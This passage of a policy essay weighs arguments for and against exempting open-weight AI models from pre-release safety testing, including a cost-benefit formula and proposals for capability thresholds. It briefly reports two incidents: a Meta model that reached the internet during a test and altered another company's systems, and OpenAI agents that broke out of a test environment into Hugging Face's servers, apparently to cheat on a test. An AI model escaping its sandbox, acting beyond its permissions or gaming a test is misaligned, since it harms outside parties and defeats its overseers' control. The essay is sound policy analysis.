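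He wants officials to test high-risk systems as people run them, with their tools, permissions and network access. He thinks a model in a repository gains the authority to act only when someone runs it as an agent with passwords and a live connection.

MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because someone might remove them. The comparison is imperfect because a closed developer can still use filters and ban customers. But trained refusals stop some casual misuse, so knowing whether they work has some value.

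MacCarthy's better argument is about Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, nearly four weeks after making the model available to the public. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that version from the tests 1.1 had to go through just because people could download it. No malicious user had asked Muse Spark 1.1 to attack that company, so the argument about stripped safeguards doesn't rebut his point.

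The argument also fails for worst-case testing. OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals before testing it, so their result still applied after other people published versions without them. If users can easily remove safeguards, that is a good reason to measure the model's underlying abilities rather than rely on a count of refusals.

Oktenli could reply that even a worst-case test can't cover the tools that people will connect to the model next year. That is true, so nobody should treat a pass as a certificate of safety. Officials could reduce the false reassurance by publishing what the testers tried without approving any model. His own proposal also has a gap, because a criminal who runs the same weights at home won't submit to testing as a power company can with its AI agent.

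### The release adds little risk

The strongest safety argument for less testing is the marginal-risk argument. If attackers can already download a model as capable as Kimi K3, a weaker model adds little to what they can do, so the weaker model's developer could argue that an expensive test would protect nobody.

Atkinson calls this argument "whataboutism" and compares it to a chemical company excusing its own pollution because other companies have already polluted the water. The comparison only partly holds. A second factory makes the water worse, but a second copy of the same instructions gives an attacker no new information. The harm does accumulate when each model is slightly better, cheaper or easier to run than the last, as in the example of ten developers who each add 5%.

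His argument is stronger when developers compare their models with search engines instead of other models. A generative model can cheaply produce large amounts of new material, whereas a search engine only finds existing pages. That volume matters in fraud, because an attacker who sends 100,000 messages needs only a few to succeed.

Letting each developer justify its release by pointing to what is already public would also let the least careful developer set the standard for all of them. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its closed Claude Opus 4 would help with weapons in 2025, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general comparison that July. The higher general score doesn't show that R1 was as useful to someone making weapons.

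The argument can justify a smaller test but not skipping testing altogether, because without a test the developer would only be guessing that its model is weaker than Kimi K3. The developer could check this on a few well-chosen tasks and stop there if the results are clear.

### The burden on small developers

Testing has large fixed costs, which large companies can absorb. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". If a testing duty drives small developers out, customers will depend on fewer suppliers, which is itself a safety problem.

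Critics suspect that some large companies want this result. They call this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. David Sacks has made the charge, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warns in Tom's Hardware against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American laboratories called for slower development just as cheap Chinese models were taking their customers, though she thinks they also have real safety concerns. Von Thun points to the EU's AI Act, including its duty of adversarial testing, as a way to stop companies from deciding for themselves what counts as safe, and he doesn't conclude that governments should require less testing.

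A company's motives are a reason to read its proposal carefully, but the details matter more than who suggested it. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Dario Amodei's plan to exempt less capable models "the right structure" but adds that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. The laboratories also do not always want the same rules. According to Axios, Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them.

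An exemption for open weights would also be a clumsy way to help small companies. It would cover Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia, which publish weights and can easily afford tests, but not a five-person startup that keeps its model closed. If the problem is the cost to small developers, a subsidy or a rule based on size would address it more directly.

Being left out of testing can even put small developers at a disadvantage. In September 2026 more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish its testing framework. They complained that officials had shown it only to selected companies, largely excluding smaller and open-source developers, and that this secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories, The Next Web reports. Nearly 200 startups, organised as the Little Tech Association, have also asked for something other than an exemption: they urged the administration to use targeted safeguards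 instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to a separate Next Web report.

Capability thresholds may not spare small developers for long. The experts drafting the EU's Code of Practice expected its safety rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this in *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, because small teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art systems, partly from other people's open models. If Hugging Face is right, some small teams will have models as dangerous as Google's. These teams may need help paying for the tests, but testing is just as necessary to protect people from their models.

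### Models from abroad

Oktenli argues that China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower or more expensive to release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models already accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on the platform in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. If testing delays American developers and Chinese ones skip it, more companies may build on models with weaker safeguards, so the testing rule could reduce safety.

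MacCarthy would avoid this by requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. The EU already applies its duties to foreign developers this way. He also thinks the United States gave up leverage by exempting open models, since China would have had more reason to cooperate on AI risks if its companies had needed to pass American tests.

Sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce such a rule. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding.

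The comparison with guns is weak, because one person can copy a file for everyone else for free. Khawam (2026) similarly concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. But MacCarthy's proposal could work before the developer publishes anything. A Chinese company would have a commercial reason to test its model first if it wanted American customers. If it didn't, other governments could reach it only through its own. Anthropic's Amodei also accepts this limit, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it is also at risk.

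The foreign-competition argument is about who sells the most models. A Chinese closed model that skipped American tests would have the same advantage over an American closed model, but officials did not exempt closed models.

### When a test is worth its cost

These arguments are easier to compare once each is attached to a quantity. On average, a test before release is worth its cost if

p · d · L(1 − r) > c + (1 − p) · f · B

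where

- p is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability;
- d is the chance that the test detects the ability if it exists;
- L is the loss the ability would cause after release;
- r is the share of that loss that people could still avoid after release;
- c is the cost of the test;
- f is the chance that the test wrongly flags a harmless model;
- B is the cost of such a false alarm, mainly the benefits people lose when the developer holds back a harmless model.

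The left side is the average loss the test prevents. The right side is the cost of the test plus the average loss from false alarms. The rule assumes that the developer responds to a bad result by fixing the model or keeping the weights private.

Take a test that costs $2 million, detects a dangerous ability 60% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. Each false alarm costs $20 million, the possible loss is $1 billion, and nobody can avoid any of it after release, so r is 0. In millions of dollars, the test pays if

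600p > 2 + (1 − p) × 1

which gives p > 3/601, or about 0.5%. The test is worth requiring if there is more than about one chance in 200 that the model has the dangerous ability.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them for a real model, but they show which assumptions matter. The table keeps p at 1% and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Case | Average loss prevented | Average cost | Does the test pay? |
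|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, r = 0 | $6 million | $3 million | Yes |
| People can avoid 70% of the loss after release, r = 0.7 | $1.8 million | $3 million | No |
| The test only counts refusals and detects 5% of dangerous abilities | $0.5 million | $3 million | No |
| The model is weak and could cause a loss of only $10 million | $0.06 million | $3 million | No |
| The test delays the release, which costs users $5 million | $6 million | $8 million | No |

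A closed developer can still act after release, so its r may well be 0.7, while an open-weight developer's r is closer to 0. If all the other numbers are equal, the rule therefore favours testing the open-weight model and skipping the test for the closed one, the reverse of the American exemption. In practice the other numbers are rarely equal, because the best closed models are usually more capable, which raises p and L. A closed developer's r also falls if someone steals the weights.

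Someone who believes that public inspection makes open models safer can use a higher r. At p = 1%, the public would have to prevent about half of the loss after release before the test was no longer worthwhile. Showing that it does would require evidence that repairs and warnings reach the people at risk, which is hard to find for copies that nobody updates.

The marginal-risk argument lowers L, because L should count only the loss that this release adds. But L can still be very large. If the possible loss is $100 billion, far less than covid-19 cost the world, the test would be worth its cost at odds of one in 20,000.

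The best argument for dropping the testing duty is that testing can delay a release. In the original example, the test gains $3 million on average. If it delays the release by 30 days, that gain disappears once users lose $100,000 in benefits a day, as they would with a model that saves 100,000 people a dollar a day. Delays of this length are a real possibility. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in Congress in November 2026, that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model, and possibly 30 more. With a 60-day delay, the break-even loss falls to $50,000 a day.

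The bill limits the harm from delay by generally letting a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. A developer can also offer a hosted version during the wait, so that users lose only what they would have gained from having the weights. The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be measured against what people could use without it. If they can use an almost identical model in the meantime, they lose little by waiting.

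Unless the law requires it, a developer will often skip a test that society would want, because it pays for the test and suffers from any false alarm, while most of the loss from a dangerous model falls on other people. Fear of lawsuits might correct this, but Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack. Until courts settle that question, this mismatch is a good reason to make testing a legal duty when the expected loss is large enough.

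### Looking for dangers nobody has listed

The rule works only for dangers that somebody has identified, because nobody can estimate p or L for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. The belief that open models are safer has the same limit, since it rests on experience with known jailbreaks, backdoors and kinds of attack. Even if that experience were entirely reassuring, it would provide little evidence about dangers that nobody has identified.

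Hugging Face raised a serious objection to broad testing duties in its March 2025 comments. The draft code required developers to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company accepted the first, because testers can measure cyber abilities and developers can share the cost. It called the other three an "impossible challenge" for open developers. It argued that scientists had not agreed on how to assess these risks, so a developer could not prove that it had been careful enough. It said large closed companies could produce something that looked relevant, but small open ones that relied on established science could not. Hugging Face suggested making the three optional, at least until the next review in two years, but the final code kept all four.

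Hugging Face's comments described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition, since OpenAI regained control and the agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test, but it came much closer than Hugging Face had expected. The company's staff know the field well, and their view was common at the time. If well-informed people can be wrong about which dangers are plausible, testers should spend some of their time looking for dangers beyond those already considered plausible.

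The other part of Hugging Face's objection still stands. No developer can prove that its model has no unknown dangers, and a small company would not know when it had looked hard enough. A reasonable duty would therefore specify the effort required. It could require the developer to run the model on varied work for a set number of hours, keep the records, have somebody read them, and report anything strange. An inspector could check all of that. Some of the records will already exist, because developers run models through long tasks to measure the models' abilities.

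Advocates of openness have a good argument that exploration benefits from variety, even more than ordinary red-teaming does, and that a company's employees tend to share the same assumptions. A student in Lagos may try something that would never occur to an engineer in San Francisco. She can do more once she has the weights, but she can do much of this earlier with a hosted preview, while the developer can still change the model. Her work is a reason to invite outsiders in early, but it can't replace the developer's own search, because nobody can know in advance that she will find the problem, or find it before an attacker does.

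### Narrower ways to lighten the duty

Capability thresholds have the widest support. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wants compulsory, capability-based rules that require models to be evaluated before deployment. Amodei also wants a threshold, and even Oktenli ends his defence of the exemption by writing that "Capability should trigger scrutiny". The decision rule supports a threshold too, because if a weak model could cause at most a $10 million loss, the $2 million test is worth its cost only if the chance of a dangerous ability exceeds 43%.

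It is hard to tell which side of the threshold a model is on. An inexpensive screening test would be a better guide than training compute, and models that do well on it would then take the full test. Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and document the test methods. They also warn against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones get very little.

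American lawmakers may soon have to choose a threshold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses that month. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, but that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

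Shared testing would deal with the cost more directly. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The rules would apply to all such models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Startups and universities with less capable models would not have to take part, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

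Under this plan the leading laboratories would pay, and Fortune (2026) reports that the board would include independent experts and representatives of the open-source community. A small developer with a powerful model could get a test it could not afford on its own. The body could also keep the most sensitive biology questions secret and still use them on everyone's models. But the laboratories that paid for it might expect influence over its thresholds, which would bring back the worry about capture. Public money would reduce that risk. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill in Congress, prefers government testers for a different reason. He says outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them.

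The Manhattan Institute's proposal would produce more open models without exempting any of them from testing. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The schedule could put pressure on evaluators to pass a model on time, so they would need the power to delay a release.

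Developers can also reuse test results. Hugging Face welcomed the drafters' effort to avoid duplicate work on models derived from others, but it also wanted developers to share their evaluations and criticised the draft for discouraging this. A company that builds on a tested model could then test only what its changes may have affected, including the model's refusals. Reuse is less safe for open-ended testing, because two models with the same scores on every known test may behave differently in a situation that no test covers.

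Atkinson suggests a safe harbour for non-profit institutions whose main purpose is science, provided they release their work only for non-commercial use and on share-alike terms, and give access only to verified researchers. Others could ask a democratic body for an exemption and explain why they need it. He designed the proposal mainly for copyright and similar problems. A model released on his terms would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because the public could not download it.

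Such a safe harbour would be a suitable way to exempt models from testing if they are unlikely to be dangerous. It would be risky for a very capable model, because restricted access can fail, as it did with Meta's first LLaMA model. A university that wanted to share a model with strong virology skills would therefore need to know how it could be misused before sharing it.
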